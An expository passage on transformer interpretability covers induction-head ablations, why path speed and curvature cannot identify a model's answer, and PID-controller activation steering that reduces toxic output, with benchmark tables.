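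This account makes testable predictions. If the heads match and copy tokens regardless of meaning, they should work on nonsense. Elhage and colleagues tested this with random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. Deleting the heads should destroy the model's ability to predict sequences from the prompt. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero in models that had learned to predict artificial sequences this way. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Deleting the same number of other heads had little effect.

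A component-level account can predict specific mistakes from a model's weights before anyone has seen the model make them. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found attention heads that determine where to attend separately from what to copy. A head that raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must therefore also raise the probability of the wrong pairings, "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

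The induction-head account has limits too. Two-layer models without MLPs are far simpler than the models people use, and Elhage and colleagues say this approach can probably explain only a small part of a large model. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that the heads also contribute to learning from a prompt more generally, a much broader claim than that they copy B after A. It acknowledges that the earlier definition of an induction head was vague.

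A trajectory account of the same example would show the stream at position 5 moving a long way in layer 2, perhaps towards B. This helps in deciding which layer to examine. But the first half of the computation happens at position 2, so recording only the last token, as Fernando and Guitchounts did, would miss it. Even if both paths were recorded, their shapes would not show that the second movement depends on the first.

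### What speed and curvature leave out

Suppose the stream has three coordinates. The first represents A, and the other two give the scores of B and C. At the last position of "A B … A", the state starts at (1, 0, 0), layer 1 adds (1, 0, 0), and layer 2 adds (0, 3, 0). If B and C are the only options, the model gives B a probability of 95 percent.

For "A C … A", layer 2 adds (0, 0, 3) instead, and C gets the 95 percent. In both cases the steps have lengths 1 and 3, and the path turns by 90 degrees between them. Speed, acceleration, curvature and total distance are therefore identical, although the answers differ. They would also be identical if the model mistakenly answered C to the first prompt. These measures could still correlate with errors if mistakes tended to involve longer or more crooked paths, but they can't identify the answer.

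The same holds for any rotation or reflection of a path, since neither changes lengths or angles. This is partly an advantage. Elhage and colleagues point out that we could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. A measure that changed under such a rotation would depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. But if the path rotates and the matrix that turns the final state into scores does not, the answer changes even though the measures stay the same.

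Speed can also change when the computation doesn't. In a model without normalization, we could multiply the second coordinate by ten and divide every weight applied to it by ten. The model would give the same answers, but layer 2's step in the first example would have length 30 instead of 3. So comparing speeds between two models, or between two parts of one stream, means little unless we have a reason to treat their scales as comparable.

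Trained classifiers avoid the first problem because they read the actual coordinates, but they need labelled examples and must be trained separately for each model. Damirchi and colleagues acknowledge that what their LSTM learns is harder to interpret than an attention head or a circuit. It may detect that "C" is wrong without indicating why the model favoured it.

### Steering with a controller

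Another way to test an account is to use it to change what a model does. In activation steering, researchers add a vector to the residual stream to change the output, for example to make it less toxic. They usually get the vector by averaging the activations for two sets of prompts, such as toxic and harmless ones, and subtracting one average from the other.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat this difference as the error signal of a PID controller. Whereas PIDformer builds a controller into the architecture, this method leaves the weights alone and treats the layers as time steps. If r(k) is the difference between the averages at layer k, the vector they add is

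u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i (r(0) + … + r(k−1)) + K_d (r(k) − r(k−1))

As in PIDformer, the three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Suppose the error falls from 4 to 2 to 1 over three layers, and the three gains are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. If the accumulated error is the sum from the first two layers, the correction at the third layer is 1 + 0.6 − 0.05 = 1.55.

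Ordinary steering uses only the first term, so it can leave a permanent gap, as proportional control alone did in the PIDformer example. The second term closes the gap but can overshoot, and the third term is meant to reduce the overshoot. Nguyen and colleagues prove versions of these results and show the same pattern in a randomly initialized 150-layer model and in Qwen2.5 3B.

However, each layer in a trained model does something different, and the stack may end before the gap settles, so whether the extra terms help has to be measured. Nguyen and colleagues steered two models away from toxic text and tested them on 1,000 prompts. A trained classifier and a language model each judged what percentage of the outputs was toxic:

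| | Gemma 2 2B, classifier | Gemma 2 2B, model as judge | Llama 3 8B, classifier | Llama 3 8B, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.2 | 13.4 | 5.8 | 15.0 |
| First term only, layers treated separately | 1.1 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| First term only, layers treated in order | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| All three terms | 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 4.4 |

"In order" means that the averages at each layer already include the effects of steering the layers below it. The full controller gave the lowest toxicity in every column, but steering of any kind produced most of the reduction, and the difference between the third and fourth rows is about the size of the variation between runs. The difference was clearer with a second language-model judge, where toxicity on Llama fell from 5.7 to 4.9 percent.

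Steering slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Gemma's score fell from 53.1 percent to 51.8 with the first term alone and 51.3 with all three. Llama's fell from 65.3 percent to 64.2 and 64.5, respectively. Nguyen and colleagues also steered an image generator towards "cyberpunk" and "steampunk" styles. At medium strengths, the full controller produced more of the intended style than the simpler method, but the images matched their descriptions slightly less well.

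None of this shows that the models contain feedback. Researchers choose the target, measure the error and set the gains. A thermostat can likewise control a room that can't regulate its own temperature. The added feedback is also limited, because the error comes from averages over training prompts and the controller doesn't measure how far the current text is from the target. Once researchers have computed the vectors, steering a new prompt is open-loop control.

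The method also controls averages rather than individual answers. The theorems concern the gap between two average activations, while experiments link closing that gap to less toxic text. We can't predict from a smaller gap which of the 1,000 outputs will change, or what the model will write instead.

### Asking which component and asking how the stream moves

Defenders of trajectory measures say that critics judge the measures by the wrong question. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) write in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* that circuit analysis is for finding "who", while trajectory geometry is for finding "how the whole system moves". In one example, they compare the vectors for "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about savings, measuring the distance between them at each layer to find the depth at which the meanings separate. Finding that depth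 doesn't require knowing which heads are responsible for the separation.

This reply is fair about timing and averages. A list of heads doesn't immediately show where in the stack a model settles on a meaning, and nobody has a complete list for a large model. Dynamical tools can also explain how a component arises during training, which, unlike a standard forward pass, applies one update rule repeatedly. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer as it learned to complete patterns. They proved that its weights stay within a 19-dimensional space during training, and found that only three of those dimensions account for the appearance of an induction head. The time until the head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples it.

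The reply doesn't help when someone uses the shape of a path to explain a particular answer. For example, Pandey and colleagues suggest that sharper turns indicate harder reasoning, but their reasoning prompts also differ in wording from their simpler comparison prompts. They say their findings are observational and don't show that any geometric property causes a model's behaviour. Their numbers also need independent confirmation, because one figure caption refers to "mock data".

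Both groups propose experiments that would connect the two approaches. Pandey and colleagues expect that changing the stream before the two meanings of "bank" separate will redirect the model more effectively than changing it afterwards. Damirchi and colleagues suggest replacing the outputs of individual heads and MLPs and measuring how their classifier's score changes. In the "A B … A" example, replacing the previous-token head's output at position 2 should change both the path at position 5 and the model's answer. If the score changed when, and only when, the answer did, the classifier would be tracking something the model uses.
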